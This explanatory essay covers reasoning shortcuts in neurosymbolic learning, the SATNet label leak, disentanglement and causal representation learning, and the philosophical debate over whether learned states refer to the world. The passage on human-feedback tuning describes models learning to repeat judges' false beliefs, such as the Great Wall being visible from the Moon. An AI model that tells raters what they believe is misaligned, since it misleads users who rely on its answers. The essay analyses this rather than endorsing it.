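A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. If training only penalises violations of "if there is a red light, stop", a network that never detects red lights will never break the rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this separately from learning the wrong meaning.

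Marconato and colleagues relate shortcuts to Harnad's distinction between discriminating and identifying. The car's network discriminates between scenes well enough for the task but misidentifies them. Its concept "pedestrian" is wrong because it differs from what the person who wrote the traffic rule meant by the word. Latplan's z36 can't be wrong in this way, since nobody intended it to mean anything, but training may still have left its meaning open.

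### When a wrong map is still optimal

Let g be the true concepts in a scene, and suppose that the network treats all scenes with the same true concepts alike. Its behaviour then amounts to a map α, which turns the true concepts g into the learned concepts α(g). The intended map leaves every g as it is. If β(g) is the label that the rules give to g, the system gets every training label right when

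β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

A reasoning shortcut is any map that meets this condition but differs from the intended one. To remove shortcuts, a designer can change the rules, train on more combinations of concepts, restrict the maps the network can learn, or add requirements to the training objective.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count these maps. If the training data cover every combination of concepts and M combinations share a label, the map can send each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities for that label. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps fit, of which 26 are shortcuts.

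The same method works for exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The combinations 00 and 11 share a label, as do 01 and 10, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit. If a single network reads each bit separately, it must read every 0 the same way and every 1 the same way. Only two maps then fit, the intended one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. If the same network has to add the bits instead, only the intended map fits, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different answers.

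The main theorems assume that the label depends on the image only through the true concepts. Most also assume that every image has definite true concepts and that the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one label. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 would violate the assumption of definite concepts.

Suppose the assumption about labels holds and the network can learn any map. The intended concepts are then not the only optimum whenever two combinations share a label, even with unlimited data. Conversely, if there are no shortcuts, any system that predicts labels optimally must have the right concepts. This result requires all three assumptions and a fourth, called *extremality*. Extremality means that the system is less confident in its answer when the network divides its confidence between two combinations with different labels than when the network chooses one combination.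 Standard probabilistic systems satisfy this. Some systems that use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, may not.

Another theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate from 2024 work by Yang and others, shows that a network can have no error on the labels and unlimited error on the concepts, meaning that it gives some true concepts no probability at all. Such a network exists if the average number of concept combinations that a training label rules out is below the maximum. In the driving example, "stop" rules out one of the four combinations and "go" rules out three, so the average is 2 if both labels are equally common. The maximum is 3, where each label would leave only one combination. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce such a network.

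Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a more encouraging result in 2023 for cases where the same network reads k parts of the input separately and repeating a concept k times gives a different label for each concept. Addition meets the second condition, because two 6s make 12 and two 7s make 14. XOR doesn't, because 00 and 11 have the same label. When both conditions hold, reducing the label error also reduces the concept error, though the concept error may shrink only as fast as the k-th root of the label error. With two digits, a label error of 1% could still leave a concept error of around 10%, multiplied by a constant. The training set with two sums had no repeated digits, so it lacked the examples this result relies on.

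Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents countrss, a program that turns the condition on α into a logical formula and counts its solutions before anyone trains a network. For the XOR of three bits, with every combination in the training data, it finds 24 maps, including the intended one. Each map combines one of the six ways to order the bits with one of the four ways to flip an even number of them (none or two). For AND, which is true only when all three bits are 1, it finds only the six reorderings.

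With a single training example, XOR admits 192 maps. AND admits 48 if the example is true and 336 if it is false, because seven of the eight combinations make AND false, so a false example excludes very few maps. The program considers only fairly regular maps. If a network could treat the three bits jointly in any way, 65,536 maps would fit XOR even with complete data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) takes a related approach by checking whether a set of rules leaves any shortcuts, rather than counting them.

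### Visual Sudoku and the leaked labels

A system can also fail before it reaches a shortcut, by never finding concepts that work. SATNet, introduced in 2019, is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. In its best-known test, it learned to solve Sudoku from images of handwritten digits, apparently without anyone telling it which digit each image showed. An ordinary image network read the 81 cells, with a 0 for each empty one, and the SATNet layer filled in the grid. Its developers reported that, after training on 9,000 puzzles, the system solved 63.2% of 1,000 new ones.

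Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, examined the code and found that the digit labels had leaked into training. The program compared every cell of the output with the solution, including the cells already given in the puzzle. This is harmless when the input consists of symbols, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged. When the input consists of images, an error in one of those cells means that the image network has misread a digit. The comparison then supplies the correct label, so the program was in effect training an ordinary digit classifier.

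Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the comparison and trained the system ten times from different random starting points. It still solved 97.6% of new puzzles when the input was symbols, but none when the input was images, and the image network never classified digits better than chance. Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs on images failed completely, and the average across all ten was 11.9%.

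This is strong evidence against the original claim, but it isn't evidence of a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut produces right answers. Training may have been unable to find a good solution, rather than having too many to choose from. A simpler test by Chang and colleagues also suggests this. The image network sees one digit and selects one of ten internal symbols, and the SATNet layer learns which output goes with each symbol. Any of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing digits with symbols would work if the layer learned the matching outputs, so the ambiguity is harmless and only affects which symbol stands for which digit.

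SATNet's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers configured the training. It averaged 19.9% when SATNet and the image network learned at the same fast rate. It reached 96.3% when the image network learned a hundred times more slowly, and 99.1% after further adjustments. An ordinary network without SATNet averaged 72.1%.

The failure on Sudoku was also fixable. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) restored full accuracy without the label leak by adding a pre-training stage that needs no digit labels.

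### How often the concepts are wrong

Bortolotti and colleagues built a set of tasks called rsbench to measure genuine shortcuts. They trained five kinds of system, ten times each, on three of the tasks:

- adding two digits that are either both even or both odd
- deciding whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern
- choosing safe actions in computer-generated street scenes

DeepProbLog applies its rules with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks apply them with fuzzy logic. The plain network received no rules, and neither did CLIP, which had already learned from captioned images. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts before its answer, received correct labels for a few of those concepts.

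The table gives F1 scores for labels and then for concepts. An F1 score combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
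| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

In the most striking result, DeepProbLog got almost all the digit sums right but identified individual digits about as poorly as random guessing would. It used only about half of the ten available labels, so it must have assigned the same label to digits that look quite different.

The low concept scores of the plain network and CLIP are harder to interpret. These systems have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract some from their internal activity, using a method that can add noise. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task because it was given a few concept labels, but it had the worst answers on two of the tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its final layer being too simple for those tasks.

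These results show that ordinary training settles on wrong concepts when a task allows it. They can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, because Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks they knew had shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's frequency in real applications is hard to estimate.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The example with two sums is small enough to compare several remedies exactly. The table shows how many of the 60 readings still fit after each addition to the training.

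| Addition to the training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Rebuild each image from the digit that the network read | 36 |
| Also say whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 |
| Label the images of 4 | 6 |
| Also give the product of the two digits | 4 |
| Label the images of 4 and 3 | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Two labelled digits are enough here because the sums determine the others, and because the network processes each image separately and can apply what it learns about one 4 to other 4s. Without these constraints, a flexible network might get the labelled combinations right and still get others wrong. In the worst case, someone would have to label every combination, and the 21 yes-or-no concepts in the driving dataset BDD-OIA allow about two million. A vision-language model could provide labels cheaply, but such models sometimes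 misidentify even basic visual concepts.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed by using a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes. The network assigns a new image to the concept whose prototype is nearest in its internal code. This improved the concepts on rsbench tasks with very few labels. But the method's guarantee assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster in that code, which is less likely when concepts overlap in complicated scenes.

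Adding a second task takes less work if its labels are easy to get, but the task has to be suitable. Sums and products together leave four possible readings, although Marconato and colleagues state that they leave only the intended one. The network can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing either result. Also asking which digit is larger leaves a single reading. There is no general method for finding such a combination, and some rules can't be changed much. Editing addition to exclude a shortcut, for example, would turn it into a different operation.

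Reconstruction needs no extra labels. It rules out any reading that gives two different digits the same name, because a decoder couldn't tell from that name which digit to draw. It doesn't rule out a reading that consistently gives each digit a different wrong name, so reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 is still possible. Nor would it stop the car from swapping the names for pedestrians and red lights. It also requires a decoder, and rebuilding a street scene is far harder than rebuilding a handwritten digit. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels.

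When a designer can't remove the shortcuts, it still helps to know which concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) found that existing systems don't indicate which concepts are affected, and often assign high confidence to wrong ones. Its remedy, BEARS, trains several concept extractors to get the labels right while rewarding them for using different concepts to do so. One extractor might label pedestrians "red light" while another labels red lights "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence for both concepts, but high confidence for green lights, on which the extractors agree.

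A single network often can't represent uncertainty about what its symbols mean, because most designs give each concept an independent probability. Suppose a system has learned XOR and is given the bits 1 and 0. Training can't settle whether the right reading is 10 or 01, so each should get a probability of one half. If the network gives each bit a separate 50% chance of being 1, it also gives the readings 00 and 11 a probability of one quarter each, and both produce the wrong label. An ensemble can instead contain one extractor that reads the bits as 10 and another that reads them as 01.

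The ensemble requires training several extractors, although five to ten have been enough in practice, and it does not remove the shortcuts. It may be most useful for deciding what to label, since people can label only the concepts on which the extractors disagree. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing concepts this way worked better than relying on the uncertainty of a standard system.

All of this assumes that people supply the rules. If a system also learns its rules, it can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules that compensate for them, and there may be many more shortcuts. Correct concept labels then don't guarantee that the system will learn the correct rules.

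### Variables learned without rules or labels

Latplan and other systems that learn only from images have no rules to narrow down what their symbols could mean. Many researchers hoped that such systems could still achieve *disentanglement*, which means finding the separate factors behind the images, such as position, size and colour, and giving each its own variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that disentanglement from images alone is impossible in general without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

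The main idea of the proof fits in a small example. Suppose images depend on two independent factors, an object's position z₁ and its brightness z₂, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program could draw u and v at random, convert them back into a position and a brightness, and produce the same images equally often. A learner that has only the images can't determine whether they came from z₁ and z₂ or from u and v. If the learner's variables match position and brightness, they are entangled with respect to u and v, because changing u alone changes both variables.

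The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with continuous values. For any such set of factors, infinitely many alternative sets produce the same images. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that changing a single original factor changes every factor in these alternative sets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the result holds even with an infinite supply of images.

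The theorem covers every mathematically possible way of producing images. Learning useful factors from real images may still be possible, because they may have structure that makes one solution easier to learn than another. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. If a system does find the factors that people recognise, something other than the images alone led it there, such as the design of the network, the choice of data or a few labels.

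Latplan's variables are bits, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but bits can have the same problem. Suppose each of the two lamps is lit half the time, independently of the other. One code could record whether each lamp is lit. Another could record whether lamp 1 is lit and whether the lamps differ. In both codes, the bits are independent, each is true half the time, and together they contain enough information to rebuild the picture.

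### What actions and interventions add

Actions can help the learner choose between the two codes. Each lamp has a switch. Pressing lamp 1's switch changes one bit in the code that records each lamp's state, but both bits in the code that records whether the lamps differ. If the learner can assume that each switch changes exactly one underlying fact, it can reject the second code. The only remaining ambiguity is the order of the bits and which value of each bit means "lit", and this is harmless.

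Latplan has no such theorem, but its simple action format favours the same code. With one bit for each lamp, four actions describe every possible change: turning each lamp on and turning each lamp off. If one bit records whether the lamps differ, turning lamp 1 on makes that bit true in some states and false in others, so Latplan would need two separate actions for it, and six in total. A limit of four action labels would therefore exclude the less natural code in this room.

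Researchers in *causal representation learning*, the study of how to recover hidden variables and the causal links between them, have proved general results of this kind. They usually speak of *interventions* instead of actions. Suppose the outdoor temperature affects a room's temperature. A perfect, or hard, intervention sets the room's temperature regardless of the weather, as a climate chamber would. An imperfect, or soft, intervention changes how much the weather affects it, as opening a window would.

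Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that perfect interventions can identify the hidden variables up to order and scale. Their method uses information about which values can occur together. In normal conditions a very cold day may rule out a hot room, but the climate chamber removes that restriction, so new combinations appear in the data. The proof needs no assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed or how they depend on each other. With imperfect interventions the result is weaker, because each learned variable may still be mixed with a few others.

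Other results require less knowledge of the interventions but add other conditions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) requires perfect interventions on every hidden variable, one variable at a time. It also assumes that each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, which is rarely true of the pixels in an image. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) does not make this assumption. Its basic theorem covers two hidden variables and requires data from normal conditions and from one perfect intervention on each variable. The learner must know which data come from normal conditions, but not which variable each intervention changed.

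Real actions often change several things at once. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows for this, even when nobody knows which variables changed, provided the interventions are varied enough. Hard interventions then identify every variable up to order and scale. Soft ones leave each variable mixed with its causes, so a learned "room temperature" variable might also contain some of the outdoor temperature.

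These proofs generally assume unlimited data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for limited data, and shows that the number of interventions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. This is because an intervention can change several variables at once. For example, three interventions are enough to give each of eight variables its own pattern of changing and staying the same.

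More knowledge makes the variables easier to recover, but a learner can still recover them only as far as the available interventions distinguish them. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), this limit applies even to a learner that already knows the causal links and which variables each intervention changes.

Latplan's image pairs most resemble the data in a 2022 result that *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises. That result uses observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention, with the same background influences in both. But Latplan's puzzles don't fit the simple case where each action changes one variable. Sliding a tile moves both the tile and the gap, which changes four bits in a code with one bit for each tile in each place.

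The commands given in a game or to a robot are even further from perfect interventions. An agent may know that it gave the command "right" without knowing which parts of the scene the command changed, and the effect may depend on whether a wall is in the way. Such commands are still valuable evidence, as the true labels were for latent action models, but turning that evidence into a guarantee requires justifying an assumption about what the commands change.

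A learner can provably recover the right variables and still have an incorrect causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which the learner recovers two variables up to order and scale, but its model still doesn't validly describe what happens under the interventions. A valid description requires additional assumptions.

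## Whether learned states refer to the world

A proof of identifiability shows that a learned variable matches one of the variables behind the data, but it can match that variable without being about it. Two clocks can keep the same time without either being about the other. Suppose a system trained on images has learned one bit for each lamp in the two-lamp room, and the first bit is true whenever lamp 1 is lit. The bit could be about the lamp, about a bright patch in the picture, or about nothing until a person reads it as "lit".

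In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first released in 2023 and published in its final form in 2026, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a language model's learned states can be about the world without a person to interpret them. They leave aside whether the model understands anything. Language models compute with *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, instead of the arbitrary tokens Harnad had in mind. A model turns each piece of text into a vector, and training adjusts the vectors to predict the next piece, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "horse" and "donkey", end up with similar vectors. But the position of the "horse" vector among other vectors doesn't obviously connect it to horses, any more than a definition in Chinese connects the Chinese word for "horse" to horses.

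### Five senses of "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different connections.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and stored impressions of kicking a ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
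| Communicative | One speaker's understanding of an expression and another's | A listener asks a speaker to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of knowledge | MYCIN, an early medical program, looks up symptoms in its rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds connect representations to more representations. Two speakers can settle on a shared meaning only if their words and thoughts already mean something. MYCIN's rules consist of symbols whose meaning still has to be explained. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out a further weakness of relations between words: indefinitely many networks of words are consistent, and nothing inside a network shows that it is the one that fits our world. Words like "and" and "or" may be an exception, since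 their meaning arguably consists entirely of the inferences people draw with them.

They object to Harnad's account of sensorimotor grounding because linking "horse" to iconic and categorical representations links it to other states of the same system, without explaining how those states came to be about horses. If an icon is about horses because it resembles them, someone still has to explain why resemblance is enough.

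Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that only referential grounding matters here, but denies that anyone has solved the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, adds that relations between words can't replace reference, but that if a text-only system can refer to anything, it does so through those relations. The argument by elimination shows only that the other four kinds of grounding are insufficient, so they may still be relevant.

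### What Harnad could reply

Harnad could say that this objection leaves out half of his proposal, the causal chain that starts with horses outside the system and runs through the senses to the response "horse". He made a similar point in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), after reading the paper's abstract and skimming the rest. He wrote that a word such as "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples in the world. On this view, that ability grounds the word, and a stored picture is at most part of how the ability works.

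This is a good answer to the charge that Harnad connects representations only to other representations, but it doesn't settle what a symbol is about. The causal chain from horse to symbol also includes the light and the image on the retina, and, as Müller argued, causation alone doesn't determine which link the symbol is about. Suppose the horse filter also responds to donkeys at dusk. Most people would call that a mistake, but a critic could insist that the symbol means "horse, or donkey at dusk", in which case the system is never wrong. Before Harnad can say that a system *recognises* horses, he needs some standard by which its response to the donkey is incorrect.

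In Harnad's scheme, the network learns its filters from feedback about names, and that feedback would have counted the donkey as an error. So Harnad needs a history of learning as well as a causal chain, which is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière require. They still disagree about whether the causal chain can run entirely through other people's words.

### Information, use and error

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their positive account from theories of *representational content*, which try to explain how a state of a brain can be about something. Such a theory can't begin with states that already have meaning, or it would be circular. Their version has three requirements:

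1. The state must carry information about the thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges, because edges in the scene make them fire.
2. The system must use the state because of that information. Every effect carries information about its cause, so without this requirement every puddle would represent rain.
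3. The state must have the *function* of carrying the information, which it gets from selection or learning. A heart's function is to pump blood, because the pumping done by earlier hearts explains why animals still have them. Evolution likewise kept the edge cells because they responded to edges.

The third requirement makes error possible. In a well-known illusion, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Some of the edge cells fire although there is no edge. They are failing at what evolution selected them for, so they *misrepresent* the scene. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Errors can even be common. A prey animal may do well to treat fifty harmless rustles as predators if this means it never ignores a real one.

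The final version condenses the account into two conditions. A state must have a suitable causal and informational link to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. This allows for the possibility of error, which Bielecka found missing in FOTOC.

These requirements are easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the philosophers' 2026 blog post about the paper, asked what distinguishes a language model from an ordinary automatic controller, since people also design controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the furnace, and engineers chose it because it bends. By this account, it may well represent temperature.

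Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a thermostat's strip refers to something. They point out that a brain cell can represent an edge without knowing anything about edges, so they expect simple systems to have states that refer. But reference in this sense is much less than the understanding Searle was asking about, and the strip still isn't a symbol by Harnad's definition.

### A bit trained on images

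The lamp bit meets the first requirement if the training pictures are photographs, because the lamp causes the light that reaches the camera. A program generated most of Latplan's puzzle pictures, so their causal chain leads back to an arrangement in the program's memory rather than to physical tiles. The second requirement is also easy to meet, because a planner uses the bits to work out which actions are possible.

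The third is much harder. Suppose lamp 1 is switched off but reflects sunlight, so it looks lit in the photograph and the bit comes out true. If the bit's function is to track the lamp, it has misrepresented the room. But training rewards an autoencoder only for rebuilding pictures accurately, and the bit helps to draw a bright lamp, so by that standard it is about the picture and has done its job.

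Training on actions strengthens the case that Latplan's bits refer to the world. Latplan also has to predict the second picture's bits from the first picture's bits and an action. If someone turns the lamp off but the reflection stays, a bit that tracks brightness doesn't change as it should, and the prediction fails. Over many pairs of pictures, this favours bits that track the switch rather than the glare. Success is still measured on codes for pictures, but it depends more on how the room works. A robot that acted on its plans and learned from their failures would have a still stronger claim, as Konidaris's robot did, because a wrong symbol could make it fail at its task.

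Of the systems that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, CLIP is the closest to this one. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The pictures and captions carry plenty of information about the world, but CLIP is trained to match them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure to track anything beyond what the matching requires. They doubt that CLIP refers at all.

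### The octopus and the sensorigraph

A well-known thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) suggests that a model trained on text alone can't do better than one trained on pictures. In it, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but has never seen the objects the islanders write about. One day it cuts the cable and answers both of them itself.

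Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would eventually fail, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer questions like this well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière instead suppose that the islanders never notice the change. Even in this version, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only because the islanders read them as English.

The 2023 version responds with its own thought experiment, in which millions of people have an implant from birth, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers then train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds from the seconds before. The network's words are very closely tied to sights, sounds and movements, so it has ample sensorimotor grounding.

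The sensorigraph network has also never interacted with the world. It has only recordings of other people's interactions with it, just as a language model has only their writing. The recordings contain far more information about how things look and behave, but this is a difference of degree. Anyone who thinks the octopus's signals mean nothing because the octopus only learned patterns in data should therefore be equally doubtful about the network's states.

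The comparison is a good argument against the idea that sensory data are enough. It is weaker against Harnad, who requires the ability to recognise and manipulate apples, not recordings of people who have it. He could say that neither network's words are directly grounded until it can act, and that the sensorigraph network would need much less help once it had a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière left the sensorigraph out of the 2025 version of the paper.

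### Can reference pass through text?

A language model is connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. They saw horses and wrote about them, and the model learned the patterns in their writing. Some of these patterns resemble what the writing describes. People usually tell events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and they put words for closely related things near each other.

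People's thoughts are often linked to the world indirectly too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these people's thoughts can still be about uranium, because the word reached them through a chain of speakers that began with someone who had dealt with it. On this view, a language model is one more link in that chain. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) make a related case about the words a model produces, drawing on the *externalist* view in philosophy that a word refers through its history of use rather than through what the speaker knows or has experienced. The history of the words in the training text may then be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model can't grasp that history.

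Harnad replies that not all grounding can be indirect. In *Vector Grounding?*, he considers people blind from birth, who learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them. He argues that they can do this because they have grounded enough other words in their own touch, hearing and movement. He estimates that a person must ground around 1,000 words directly. A language model has grounded no words directly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now acknowledge that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

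The two sides seem to be answering different questions. Harnad's dictionary example shows that a learner with no first language couldn't find out what the words mean. An externalist holds that a word can refer to something even if its user can't find out what that is. For example, someone who has overheard the name "Peano" can ask who Peano was, and the question is about Peano. Harnad is right if grounding requires the learner to be able to pick out the referent. But if it requires only a suitable history, the regress of dictionary definitions is no obstacle, because the word's connection to the world doesn't depend on the learner working out those definitions.

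A causal chain meets only the first requirement. The model's states also need the function of carrying information about the world, and training on text rewards only predicting more text correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious on this point, but argue that such training may sometimes be enough. The two-lamp room has only four states, but people could describe them in thousands of sentences. Memorising the sentences takes far more capacity than tracking the lamps and using their states to predict the sentences, so training can favour the model to have states that track the lamps.

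Those who think learned states refer to the world find their best evidence in Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to each square being "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited this activity to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This showed that the model used these states to make its predictions, which a correlation alone wouldn't have shown.

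Othello is a very favourable case, as the philosophers recognise, because the game has fixed rules and few pieces. Experiments with Othello also can't fully distinguish a state about the board from a state about the text, because the list of moves completely determines the position, so the model can't be right about one and wrong about the other. In ordinary writing, the text often differs from the facts. If a thousand articles repeat the same false date, a model that predicts that date is right about the text but wrong about the world.

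### Tuning on human feedback

After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt. Their choices train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second network and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answers more probable.

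Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a simple version in which the judges care only about factual accuracy. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model give true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. When such a model gives a false date, it fails by the standard it was trained on, even if the false date is the more common one in its training text. Their claim concerns what counts as an error, so a model that makes many errors can still have states that refer.

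The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether a model's states are about anything, since language models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states are about anything. Some very simple animals have states that represent their surroundings, and a complex machine could produce impressive output without such states.

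A more serious problem is that the judges reward answers they believe to be true, whether or not they are. Suppose most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model learns to say so, and the internal states that produce this answer persist because the judges approve of it, even though it is false. If a state's function is whatever explains its persistence, the function here is to track the judges' opinions. The argument works where the judges check the facts carefully, because truth then explains their approval, but it mostly fails where they guess. The strength of the case for reference therefore varies by subject, even within a single model.

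Others object that people supply the meaning at every stage. Wolfgang Stegemann, another reader who commented on the 2026 blog post, argued that meaning enters through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. Floridi and colleagues similarly charge that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem. Human feedback certainly violates clause (b) of the zero semantic commitment condition, because the people who give it already understand meanings.

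Coelho Mollo and Millière can grant nearly all of this. They ask only whether a model's states refer, and those states could refer even if the model relied on other people's work, as a person does when learning the word "uranium" at school. Floridi and colleagues may therefore be right that language models get around the problem of grounding symbols autonomously, even if some of the models' states still refer. Stegemann objects more broadly that no causal description can capture meaning. If he is right, the account fails for brain cells as well as for language models.

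The paper accepts a strange consequence of its emphasis on history. Suppose someone sets an untrained network's weights at random, and they happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks now give the same answers to every question. On this account, only the trained network's states refer to the world. Nothing selected the other network's states for anything, so none of its answers counts as a success or a failure. Brief further training would begin to change that.

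Readers who find this absurd have a reason to reject the third requirement, but they then need another explanation of error. The accidental network also shows that nobody could establish reference in this sense by examining a network's weights alone.

### Why images and bodies don't settle it

If reference depends mostly on a model's training history, adding a camera or a body does not by itself change whether the model's states refer to the world. Systems such as Flamingo and LLaVA attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on text, and train only the connection between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such a system inherits whatever reference its language model had, and that the connection adds some sensorimotor grounding but no new reference.

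They reach the same conclusion about SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so its states that stand for "cup" stay the same even if the robot drops the cup a hundred times.

Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, by contrast, are trained on robots' own actions and learn to turn images and instructions into movements. The 2026 blog post adds Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, the robot's own position and recorded movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that achieve its goal, so those states plausibly have the function of tracking cups and tables.

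Images and bodies aren't sufficient for reference, because a system can have them without the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't necessary either, because text and human feedback can provide such a history. The examples support the first claim well, but the second depends entirely on the arguments about text, so anyone who rejects those arguments can still hold that a body is required.

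Harnad would also judge SayCan by what the robot can do as a whole. He has said that a language model that was also an autonomous robot and could learn to recognise and handle things "would have a shot at it". In the blog post, the philosophers leave open which part of such a combined system has states that refer. It could be the language model, a planning module or the entire loop of acting and checking, and these may have different histories.

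### Shared structure across models

A rival view is that reference depends on how learned states relate to one another instead of on their history. Colours, for example, form a pattern in which red is closer to orange than to green. If the vectors for colour words form the same pattern, that may be enough for the vectors to refer to colours.

Early experiments found many such patterns. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues recovered the approximate positions of cities from language models' vectors and predicted better than chance whether two countries shared a border. A year later, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters with examples of what "left" or "north" meant, and it applied related words correctly in new grids. It also learned from a few examples to convert colour names into the numerical codes that screens use. The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes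 these results as evidence that text-only models can mirror parts of the world's structure, at least for space and colour.

Later work compares models trained on different kinds of data. One method calculates how similar each pair of items is within each model, then checks whether the two sets of similarities agree. Suppose a text model gives dog and wolf a similarity of 0.8, dog and lorry 0.2, and wolf and lorry 0.1, while an image model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The numbers differ but their order is the same. Someone given the image model's figures without the names could work out which item was which, because the lorry is unlike the other two and the dog is more like the lorry than the wolf is.

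*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews dozens of such comparisons. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories of picture with ten words without any paired examples. When they checked every possible pairing, the best was up to 100% correct. A more practical version of the method correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard test, where guessing would give 10%.

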